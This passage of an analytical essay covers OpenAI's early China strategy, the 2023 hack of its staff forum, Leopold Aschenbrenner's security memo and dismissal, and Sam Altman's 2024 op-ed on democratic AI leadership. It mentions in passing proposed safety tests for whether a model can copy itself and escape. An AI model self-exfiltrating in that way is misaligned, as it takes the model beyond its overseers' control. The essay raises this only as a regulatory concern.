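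The case about the intelligence meetings is weaker because it depends on an anonymous official and quoted remarks, but Altman's denial is weaker too.

### China as a threat and as a customer

If the reporting on the 2017 meetings is right, Altman was using China as a rival seven years before his op-ed on the subject, and only weeks before Sutskever and Brockman wrote their letter about Hassabis and an "AGI dictatorship". In that case, OpenAI did not fear only Google in its early years and turn to China once it needed Washington. The rival depended on the audience. Marantz said in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman's comparisons with the Manhattan Project always need someone in the place of the Nazis, and that this is China "in a national security context" and Google in a corporate one.

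An intelligence official had little reason to spend public money so that one Californian lab could beat another, since AGI built by Google would still be American. The threat of Google getting there first was much more persuasive to Musk, who already distrusted its leaders, and to researchers choosing between the two employers. Because each rival was useful mainly with one audience, Altman could cite China to officials and Google to Musk and researchers in the same year without contradicting himself. Neither audience would normally hear what he told the other, and OpenAI made neither argument publicly at the time.

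The countries plan is harder to reconcile with the warnings about China. Someone who thinks it would be a disaster for the Chinese government to have AGI should not want to sell AGI to it. In July 2017 Brockman shared Musk's worry that the Chinese would take OpenAI's technology, but a few months later he was reportedly proposing to sell it to them.

On a charitable reading, if China was bound to get AGI anyway, by theft or through its own programme, selling it to all the major powers at once might have seemed safer than leaving them to race. The *Journal*'s version of the plan allows for that reading, but the bidding war does not, because it depends on the powers racing each other. Washington and Beijing would each pay because the other might, so China would be both a customer and the threat that led others to buy.

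None of this proves that Altman was insincere when he warned officials about China. The countries plan was Brockman's idea, and apart from Hedley's remark about staff, the accounts contain little about what Altman thought of it. They suggest that in 2017 OpenAI's leaders had no settled view of China as an enemy. Later commentators have treated the plan as a danger to national security. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed it in those terms, together with Altman's dealings in the Gulf, in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare. Inside OpenAI, Amodei, Hedley and some of the staff objected on such grounds, and the leadership dropped the plan when it looked likely to lose employees over it.

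## The 2023 breach and the dispute over Chinese espionage

In July 2017, Musk warned his co-founders that the Chinese would try to take whatever OpenAI developed. In early 2023, a hacker stole some of the company's secrets. The reports of the theft contain no link to China, and OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. The theft still became part of an argument about Chinese spying, because some employees thought a state could do the same more thoroughly.

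### What the hacker reached

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The *New York Times* first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous people familiar with the incident. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* confirms the date. The fullest reprint is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

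Executives told employees about the theft at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They saw no threat to national security, since they knew of no ties between the hacker and a foreign government.

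The *Times* did not report how they reached this view. A company investigating by itself cannot easily rule out a state, because intelligence services can work through private hackers, and the FBI might have known things that OpenAI did not. "No known ties" is therefore a fairly weak finding. But the lack of an outside check is not evidence that China was involved, and neither the *Times* nor its sources suggested that it was.

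The employees feared that if one hacker could get this far, China or another adversary might take technology that would later endanger American security. The headline in Honolulu mentions China, while the one in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, mentions only "others".

The general worry was reasonable. A month earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who used his company's systems to attack federal networks. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else owned her company's latest technology, though it might help a bad actor "down the road".

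### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its new superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024, on Patel's podcast, where he also spread the story of the bidding war, he gave his account of a quarrel with the company's leaders about security.

He told Patel that in 2023 he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom said it was helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", which he did not describe, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this. The board had apparently been pressing them about security. (He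 gave no date, so it is unclear whether these directors were among those who removed Altman in November 2023.)

Human resources then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning for sending the memo to the board. According to Aschenbrenner, the HR person told him that worrying about CCP espionage was "racist" and "unconstructive".

This account depends on Aschenbrenner's word. OpenAI did not address the remark in its replies to the press. Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, called the charge of racism absurd but reminded readers that they had only one side of the story. Patel thought it odd for HR to object to an employee informing the board, which is supposed to oversee the company.

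If somebody made the remark, it may have a more charitable explanation. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to bar people because of their nationality, and Matt Knight, its head of security, told the *Times* that it needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this came with some risks. An HR department might therefore be nervous about a memo that seemed to cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues. It is not publicly known whether Aschenbrenner's memo did so, and a warning about spies for the CCP, a political party, need not implicate anyone's ethnicity.

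### Why OpenAI dismissed him

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it with three outside researchers for feedback. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He did not think this was a secret, because his team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the company made a different accusation, that he had leaked to journalists.

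A company lawyer had asked him beforehand how much security AGI needed, whether the government should be involved in it, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming in the investigation and had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

Aschenbrenner said the company told him explicitly that he was being fired rather than warned "because of the security memo". When Patel asked about this, he clarified that the leak was the new offence and the earlier warning over the memo was the reason for the heavier penalty. Transformer asked OpenAI about his account while reporting *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but the company did not respond. OpenAI later told Business Insider, as NDTV reported, that it had not dismissed him over the issues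 he raised internally and with the board. In July a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *Times* that OpenAI appreciated his concerns, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his claims, including his description of its security.

The two accounts conflict over whether his concerns contributed to his dismissal. He says they did, and OpenAI denied it. Their other claims could both be true. If the leak was the offence and the earlier warning led OpenAI to fire him for it, then he was fired for leaking but would have kept his job without the memo.

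OpenAI and Aschenbrenner each had reasons to prefer their own version of his dismissal. OpenAI would not want to admit punishing someone for going to the board. Aschenbrenner was publishing a long essay about the danger from China and starting an investment fund based on his views about AGI, and being fired for warning about China made him seem more credible. But he also turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he did not want to sign an agreement that could have limited what he said about the company.

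Aschenbrenner's manner may also have been a more ordinary cause of the quarrel. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) reports that former and current colleagues said he could be abrasive, and that one was alarmed by how readily he annoyed his superiors. Aschenbrenner said that he had "ruffled some feathers" and could have been more diplomatic.

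### Whether the incident was the breach

The *Times* reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach" and alluded to the breach on the podcast. Morris went further and wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo, but the dates do not fit that claim well.

| When | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker copies material from the staff forum | Two people who spoke to the *Times* |
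| By April 2023 | Executives tell the staff | The same two people |
| 2023, after OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board | Aschenbrenner joins | OpenAI |
| Later in 2023 | He writes the memo | Aschenbrenner |
| A few weeks after the memo | The "major security incident" occurs, and he sends the memo to board members | Aschenbrenner |
| April 2024 | OpenAI dismisses him | Both |

Bourgeois told the *Times* that OpenAI had addressed the breach and shared it with the board "before he joined the company". By Aschenbrenner's account, the incident happened while he was working there and after he had written the memo. If both statements are true, he was describing a different incident. The *Star*'s shorter version of the article omits the clause about when he joined, so its readers had no reason to notice the discrepancy. A footnote at this point in Patel's transcript says that an item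 previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

The best guess is that there were two incidents, and that the second is still unidentified. A company knows when its employees started, and Aschenbrenner could easily have exposed a false date. But the *Times* may have been right, and someone else may have got the order wrong. Aschenbrenner was speaking from memory, and the reporters may have had information they did not print.

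This makes the *Times* report weaker support for his story than many readers assumed, because it does not confirm the incident that sent him to the board. A separate incident would also mean that OpenAI had a second serious lapse within about a year of the first. He did not say that China or any other state was behind it.

### What a spy could gain

Aschenbrenner's memo was about two kinds of theft, and they differ a good deal in what a rival would gain.

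A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner conceded that this did not matter much yet. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not help China much without the recipe behind it. He worried that a thief would steal the weights of a future system that could do AI research by itself. The thief could then run many copies of it to build a better one, and any American lead would disappear.

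Algorithmic secrets are the methods that let a lab reach a given level of performance with less computing power. He estimated that these methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. If American labs kept two years of progress to themselves, a rival without it would need about 10 times as much computing power to match them. With four years of progress, the rival would need about 100 times as much.

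He compared this with the export controls on chips, which he thought might triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. By his figures, one year of leaked secrets would be enough to cancel out the effect of the controls. The US government was imposing large costs on American chip companies for an advantage that American labs could lose through a poorly secured forum or a conversation at a party.

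The calculation assumes that the rival discovers nothing for itself, and Patel pressed him on this. Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and Chinese researchers might well think of an idea that fits on a napkin. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach is quick to explain but involves many details and a lot of engineering. He expected China to manage the engineering. When Patel asked why it could not then work out the new training methods as well, Aschenbrenner answered "I don't know" and gave an example from the Second World War. American physicists had kept a measurement of graphite secret, and German scientists, who had got theirs wrong, chose a worse design for their reactor. The example shows that a secret can sometimes matter a great deal, but it gives little reason to think that this one would.

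His argument makes the 2023 breach look worse, because a forum where employees discuss their newest technologies is a natural place to look for algorithmic secrets. OpenAI's executives took comfort that the hacker had taken no customer data, and the hacker had not reached the models. How much the hacker learned depends on what people had posted on the forum, which OpenAI has not published.

### The essay's case about China

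The 165-page *Situational Awareness* came out on 4 June 2024, the same day as the podcast. Its subjects include how soon AGI might arrive, security at the labs and how to control AI systems smarter than people. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that China could compete if it managed to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

His argument about China's capacity to build concerned chips and electricity. China seemed able to make chips at 7 nanometres, the level of Nvidia's A100, which American labs had used widely. He estimated that Nvidia's equivalent of Huawei's best AI chip gave only two to three times more performance for the money, though it was unclear how many such chips China could produce. In the previous decade China had also added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American labs would by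 default stay well ahead in algorithms, but that if China stole those algorithms, its capacity to build could bring it level or even put it ahead.

He wanted a large lead mainly for safety. A two-year lead would let American developers stop for six months to make sure that they controlled a dangerous system. If the lead were only two months, they could not stop for that long, and each side would rush for fear of the other. By protecting the lead, better security would give developers time to be careful.

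Aschenbrenner wrote that the CCP had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and that American labs had to improve their security before it did. This is a more careful claim than the one Altman reportedly made to intelligence officials in 2017, that a Chinese AGI project already existed. It is also harder to test, because failing to find a secret programme would not refute a prediction about what Beijing will do once it understands what AGI would mean.

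Aschenbrenner had some evidence about spying. US prosecutors had charged a Google employee, a Chinese national, with stealing AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, so the case is good reason to think an insider at OpenAI could have done something similar, though he cited no such case there. His prediction that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months was a guess, and it is difficult to check because successful spying often goes undetected.

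The essay also explains why labs might neglect security even if they took China seriously. Suppose proper security slows a lab's research by 10 percent. A lab that accepts this alone falls behind its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping secrets from China. Each lab then has a reason to wait for the others. Competition among American labs can therefore weaken the country's position against China, and a company that sincerely fears China can still do less than it thinks the country needs. This was part of Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement. He thought private companies could handle ordinary industrial espionage, but not the full effort of a state.

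Critics disputed both the timing and the framing. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the claim of imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the framing helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. If Washington treats AGI as a weapon it must have first, Beijing has reason to do the same. Aschenbrenner could answer that China would notice AGI anyway, and he told Patel that his essay mostly described what was likely to happen. But he also admitted that he did not want to "wake up the CCP more", so he accepted that what Americans say can affect what China does.

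Many of his ideas were already familiar inside the labs. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that he had packaged the labs' common wisdom well for outsiders. If so, people at OpenAI were discussing rivalry with China well before Altman wrote about it in a newspaper.

### Andreessen's "swiss cheese"

The best-known outside warning came in March 2024 from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, during an online argument with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Andreessen wrote that American AI labs had the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" and that spies could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He assumed that China was already downloading all the labs' research and code every night. He wrote that the obvious conclusion was that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once.

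Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that Andreessen later explained that he did not actually want the government to intervene. Khosla had defended OpenAI's growing secrecy, and Andreessen was trying to show that the secrecy was foolish. Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, added that a state could easily steal its intellectual property.

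Andreessen called his claim about nightly downloads an assumption and offered no evidence for it, but Aschenbrenner still quoted the passage at length in his essay. Both men believed that the labs were leaking secrets to China, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI should have secrets at all. Andreessen used the leaks to mock closed development, while Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to become far more closed, with vetted staff and data centres guarded like military bases.

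### OpenAI's security measures in 2024

OpenAI made several security announcements between May and September 2024. On 3 May, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed six measures to add to existing controls. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, the company was particularly concerned with protecting model weights, which are expensive to produce and therefore worth stealing. On 5 June, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) described how the company protected its research supercomputers. McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI hoped to help other labs and security professionals protect their own systems.

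The June post came out a day after Aschenbrenner's podcast and essay, but it was probably not a reply to them. OpenAI is unlikely to have written a technical description of its supercomputers overnight, and its May post was already on the same subject. The May post came out the month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but nothing in the public record connects it to the dismissal. Knight told the *Times* that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

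The board also formed a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led the committee, so the chief executive was helping to lead a review of his own company. In September, after the review, the committee became an independent oversight body of the board under Zico Kolter (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

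OpenAI's most striking step was to appoint Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, to its board on 13 June. He had led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) until earlier that year, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. He also joined the new committee. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) listed its supercomputers, its "sensitive model weights" and its customers' data as things to protect, and referred to increasingly sophisticated threats. It named no country, but the choice of a former NSA director, who would know a great deal about Chinese hacking, may have been enough to suggest China.

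The day after the appointment was announced, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, warned people never to trust OpenAI or its products, as Roytburg (2024) reported in *Fortune*. Closer ties with American intelligence could help OpenAI defend against foreign spies, but they also gave some users a new reason to worry about their own government.

OpenAI's announcements emphasised model weights and supercomputers. But the 2023 hacker had taken design details from an internal discussion forum, and Aschenbrenner's reasoning implied that protecting such secrets was more urgent. OpenAI may well have tightened security on its internal forums too, since firms do not usually publicise such measures.

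### The memo and the op-ed

On 25 July 2024, three weeks after the *Times* reported the breach, Altman used his *Washington Post* op-ed to call for strong security to keep hackers from stealing model weights and other secrets. This is close to what Aschenbrenner says he argued in his memo the year before, when HR reportedly told him it was racist to worry about CCP espionage.

The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not prove hypocrisy. Altman did not make the HR remark, and nobody has reported that he approved of it. Aschenbrenner's formal warning was for sending the memo to the board. He also said that when he raised security, people at the company would call it their "number one priority" but would not spend serious money on it or accept delays for it. So the leadership may have held much the same opinion throughout, while disliking the employee who kept asking what the company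 was doing about security.

Aschenbrenner's memo presented Chinese espionage as a reason for directors to question OpenAI's managers, while Altman's op-ed presented the threat from authoritarian states as a reason for Washington to help American AI companies stay ahead.

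## Altman's July 2024 op-ed and what he had said before it

Altman had argued publicly for more than a year that the United States should lead in AI when he published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. Over the same period he had also called for a licensing agency, an international inspectorate and Chinese help with safety. The op-ed's focus on China was therefore less sudden than it may seem, though he had never before contrasted a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI so sharply.

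### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he calls it essential to develop powerful AI "with democratic values in mind, and this means that U.S. leadership is critical". He did not explain why developing AI with democratic values requires U.S. leadership. His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), mentions democratic values and American leadership in neighbouring sentences but does not connect them with "this means".

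Much of the leadership he had in mind was regulatory. Senator Durbin asked how an agency with power over American companies could deal with AI from other countries. Altman answered that the United States should act first but that "to be effective, we do need something global". He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and admitted that the idea sounded naive. He thought it could work because few chips are good enough to train the best models and the United States has power over the companies in the supply chain. Washington could therefore use its lead to set international standards that other countries would have to join.

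In the United States, Altman wanted an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked for independent audits and for safety tests, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape. Montgomery, whose company had less at stake in frontier AI, did not want a new agency.

Most mentions of China came from the senators. Senator Coons said that Beijing insisted on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened open societies, so at least one senator already thought of AI in terms of competing political systems. Senator Graham told Altman that no world body would work without "the China part". Altman replied that it did not have to be a world organisation, as long as the controls had global effect.

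Altman raised China himself when Senator Welch asked what could go wrong with a regulator. He said one danger was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He added that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that small startups should have more room. He was treating China as a competitor that might overtake American industry and Google as a fellow leader. GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) also reports that he wanted oversight to concentrate on a small number of companies, including his own.

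### An inspectorate and a speech to Beijing

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described the international body in more detail in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than even AGI. Any project above some threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an authority that could inspect its systems, restrict how widely it released them and require audits. The authority could track computing and energy use, presumably because large data centres are hard to hide. Companies could begin following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law.

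The three men also wanted the leading projects to coordinate. They suggested that major governments set up a joint project that many of the existing ones would join, or that everyone agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. They wanted the authority to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. They did not name China or any other country, but the Chinese government controls speech closely and would hardly have joined on other terms.

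The IAEA is an imperfect model. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* points out that North Korea joined in 1974, expelled the agency's inspectors and left twenty years later. Inspections work only as long as countries let inspectors in, and a country close to winning a race has the most reason to refuse.

On 10 June 2023 Altman told a conference in Beijing by video link that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", according to a Bloomberg account in Caixin's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* quotes him explaining that he was addressing Chinese researchers in particular because they were among the best in the world, and aligning advanced AI, which means getting it to do what people intend, would take the best minds from everywhere. The Beijing Academy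 of Artificial Intelligence, which China's science ministry and the city government support, hosted the conference, according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI CEO Asks China For AI Rule Making*. Other Western speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, Meta's Yann LeCun and a representative of Anthropic, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*.

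Within 25 days, Altman warned senators that China might move faster and asked a Chinese audience for help. The two statements are compatible, because someone can want Chinese researchers to help make AI safe without wanting Chinese companies to build the most powerful systems first. He had also argued for global rules in front of the senators, and both speeches were public, so anyone could compare them. The statements are therefore weak evidence that he told each audience what it wanted to hear, as he reportedly did in 2017.

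### The Brookings conversation, May 2024

Almost a year later, on 7 May 2024, Altman took questions from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he said OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but also wanted AI to benefit all of humanity, including people who live under governments it disagrees with. He said the company debated the conflict between these commitments all the time and had no answer. His examples of the choices involved were where to build data centres and where to refuse access to its services.

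Altman wanted a coalition led by the United States but "fairly broadly inclusive". He did not think that letting only Americans build AI data centres would work, and said he would not feel good about it either. Members would accept some "rules of the club" against the most catastrophic harms, as countries have done with nuclear material.

Altman was hopeful about China. He expected the United States and China to disagree about many important things, but he thought they shared the goal of reducing catastrophic risk and that Americans should "try really hard" to reach an agreement on the most important safety questions. He repeatedly apologised for his lack of expertise and said he was embarrassed to answer a question about China in front of foreign-policy specialists.

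### The argument of the op-ed

Eleven weeks later, Altman was much more certain. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, quotes the op-ed, in which he gave readers a choice between two futures and wrote, "There is no third option." In one, the United States and its allies advance AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to it. In the other, authoritarian states and movements use AI to keep and expand their power.

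His next premise was that the United States led in AI but could lose its lead, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and then overtake it. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Both are evidence of ambition rather than ability, and Russia had no lab near the frontier in 2024. But he claimed only that the lead was not guaranteed, which few people would have disputed.

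He then wrote, in passages that Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* reproduces, that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would keep a close hold on its benefits in science, health and education to strengthen their own power. He said they would also force American and other companies to hand over user data, and would spy on their own citizens in new ways and build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

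These harms depend on a lead in AI to very different degrees. Cyberweapons fit the argument best, because an attacker with better AI than the defender has a real advantage. Surveillance fits it badly, because an American victory would not stop a government from watching its own citizens with the second-best AI in the world. The claim about user data is incomplete. China can already compel companies that operate in China, but to compel others it would need more leverage, perhaps because they depended on Chinese technology.

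Altman's prediction that an authoritarian country leading in AI would hoard the technology has not held up well so far. By July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asking for tighter controls because China was developing powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Publishing a model's weights is close to the opposite of hoarding it. This does not refute Altman's prediction, though, because a country that is behind has reasons to give its models away that it might lose once it was ahead.

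He concluded from these premises that the world needed a US-led coalition, and that the nations and technologists in the lead had a responsibility to choose the democratic path immediately. The day before publication, he told Axios that "we need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here", and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

### The four requests

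Altman asked for action in four areas, most of which he had already touched on at Brookings or in 2023.

| Area | What he asked for in the op-ed | What he had said before |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Joint work by government and companies to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data | He knew of no sure way to keep OpenAI's work from adversaries (May 2024) |
| Infrastructure | Far more data centres and power plants, through public-private partnerships | Private money should pay for most of it, with government help on permits and supply chains (May 2024) |
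| Commercial diplomacy | Clear rules on export controls, foreign investment, and the chips, data and code that data centres abroad may hold | Other countries should be able to build data centres too (May 2024) |
| Global governance | A body modelled on the IAEA or on ICANN, and a fund for countries that follow democratic AI protocols | An authority that can inspect AI projects and restrict their releases (May 2023) |

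The security measures were meant to ensure that "our coalition maintains the lead", which made protecting OpenAI's secrets a national interest. The 2023 breach also gave the company a practical reason to protect them.

Altman compared AI infrastructure to broadband. He wrote that early investment in fibre-optic and coaxial cable had put the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades, and that data centres would do the same for AI. The comparison is reasonable, but cables cannot fully explain the US lead, because many countries have fast broadband and no large internet companies. He told Axios that state governments also had to do more about power, water and manufacturing.

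GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes Altman as urging additional export controls. In the milder passage that Axios quotes, he asked for "clarity" about how the United States would apply its controls, which a company would want if it hoped to build or sell abroad and did not know what the rules would allow. He also wanted open-source models to be readily available to developers in partner countries, because he saw leadership in AI as partly a matter of exporting values.

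Altman's models for global governance, which he listed in one paragraph, differ considerably. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, and its founding members included the Soviet Union, so both main Cold War rivals belonged to it. ICANN, which the US government established in 1998, coordinates internet addresses and does not inspect technology. A fund open only to countries with democratic protocols would reward members of one camp. Altman still mentioned the IAEA, so he had not abandoned his 2023 proposal, but he wrote that while finding the right decision-making body was important, "the bottom line" was that democratic AI had a lead. In 2023 he had wanted the United States to use its strength to bring other countries under common rules, but he now gave priority to the strength itself.

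### Whether there is a third option

Altman describes a good future in which democracies lead in AI and share the benefits, and a bad one in which authoritarians lead and use AI to entrench themselves. But who leads and what they do with the lead are separate questions, so other outcomes are possible. The United States could lead while a few companies or officials kept most of the power. An authoritarian state could lead in some fields and give much of its technology away. Or nobody could lead by very much, which Brockman had recommended in 2016 as a way to keep bad actors in check.

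In May 2023, Altman and his co-authors had presented a joint project of major governments and an agreed limit on the speed of AI progress as serious possibilities. Under either one, AI development would not have to end in a victory for democracies or authoritarian states. As late as May 2024, Altman hoped for a safety agreement with Beijing.

Others in the industry have since asked for something similar. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to advance beyond human control. The same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for putting powerful AI in everyone's hands to guard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Both proposals are options, though they conflict and either may fail.

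The best defence of "no third option" is that an agreement needs enforcement, and a United States that had lost its lead would have little to bargain with to get the Chinese government to accept limits. Altman had made roughly this argument to the Senate when he said that American power over chips made global standards workable. But in this argument the lead is still a means to an agreement. It also leaves open how large a lead would be enough, and whether trying to enlarge it would make Beijing less willing to talk.

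In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied how such arguments work on legislators. She analysed six hearings that the same Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. She found that participants used shared stories about AI to support some forms of regulation and to cast others as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". This describes the op-ed better than it describes Altman's appearance at the first of those hearings, where he argued that a global regulator was feasible while admitting that the idea sounded impractical.

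### Who controls AI in a democracy

American leadership in AI does not by itself make AI democratic, because an American lead is in practice the lead of a few American companies, and voters do not choose their executives or approve their models. Senator Booker told Altman in 2023 that it was terrifying how few companies affected so many lives. Altman saw "benefits and danger" in having only a few labs at the frontier. The benefit was that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus was more alarmed and warned of technocracy combined with oligarchy.

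In 2023, Altman said that society as a whole should set the values and limits of AI systems. In OpenAI's post on superintelligence, he and his co-authors wrote that people around the world should decide these limits democratically, but conceded that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. An essayist in The New Atlantis doubts that this would happen, and expects political leaders to impose changes from above while technology companies gradually entrench AI in the economy.

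The 2023 post on superintelligence used "democratic" to describe a process in which people everywhere would have a say. The 2024 op-ed mainly uses the word to describe the countries where the developers live. A company can be democratic in this later sense without giving people everywhere a say.

The founders of OpenAI would have recognised the problem. The two men whom Sutskever and Brockman did not trust with AGI in 2017, Hassabis and Musk, both worked in democracies. The worry has not gone away since. Senator Bernie Sanders asked in 2026 whether a handful of billionaires would determine humanity's future with almost no democratic input, and Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, called this one of the most potent questions facing democracy worldwide. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

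Even so, there is a good case for caring which country leads. A company in a democracy faces courts, a free press, competitors and legislators who can call its chief executive to testify, as the Senate did with Altman. Those checks may be too weak for AGI, but a citizen of an authoritarian state has far fewer. Others had raised these concerns before Altman's op-ed. The US government cited Chinese surveillance as a reason for its chip controls in 2022. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, the company OpenAI's founders had feared, made the broader argument in August 2021. He wrote that China was using AI to usher in a new form of authoritarianism and that democracies had to come together in response (Schmidt (2021)).

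Altman's position is strongest if he meant that an American lead is necessary for a democratic outcome but not sufficient. In that case, his proposals for what else democracy needs should be as definite as his proposals for securing the lead.

OpenAI has since accepted part of this point. In principles for its national security work, it acknowledges that it is "not elected" and is not a government oversight body, and offers to help identify where checks and balances are falling behind the technology. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) says that governments must use AI in ways that reinforce democratic accountability. A month later, the company started an initiative to help oversight bodies scrutinise how governments use AI (OpenAI, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). Such a programme would be unnecessary if an American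 lead guaranteed democratic control. However, it does not address the power of the companies that supply the technology.

### Replies in the summer of 2024

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules, replied the day the op-ed came out. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls. But he called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces and never delivers. He wrote that Altman was asking for investments that would help his own business while offering only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. Green-Lowe also thought the subject too important to leave to a company that, he said, had just been caught trying to intimidate whistleblowers.

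The criticism is fair about the four requests, which do not include the licensing agency, safety tests or audits that Altman had described in some detail in 2023. He may have given up on Congress, since he had said at Brookings that he could not see a path to getting anything enacted. That would explain why he stopped asking for safety legislation, though he evidently still thought it worth asking for infrastructure. The group was hardly a detached observer by October, when Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) attacked him personally.

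Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, found the op-ed rather ordinary. He told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to position AI as a "national champion", and that companies in every emerging technology sector tell the government they are essential to American power and so deserve a subsidy. This is a plausible account of Altman's motive, but it does not show that his argument is wrong, because some industries that ask for help on these grounds do matter for national power.

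Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about such companies taking the data from the people who created it. She also pointed out that Altman, who was asking for more power plants, had not mentioned how AI's heavy use of electricity affects the climate.

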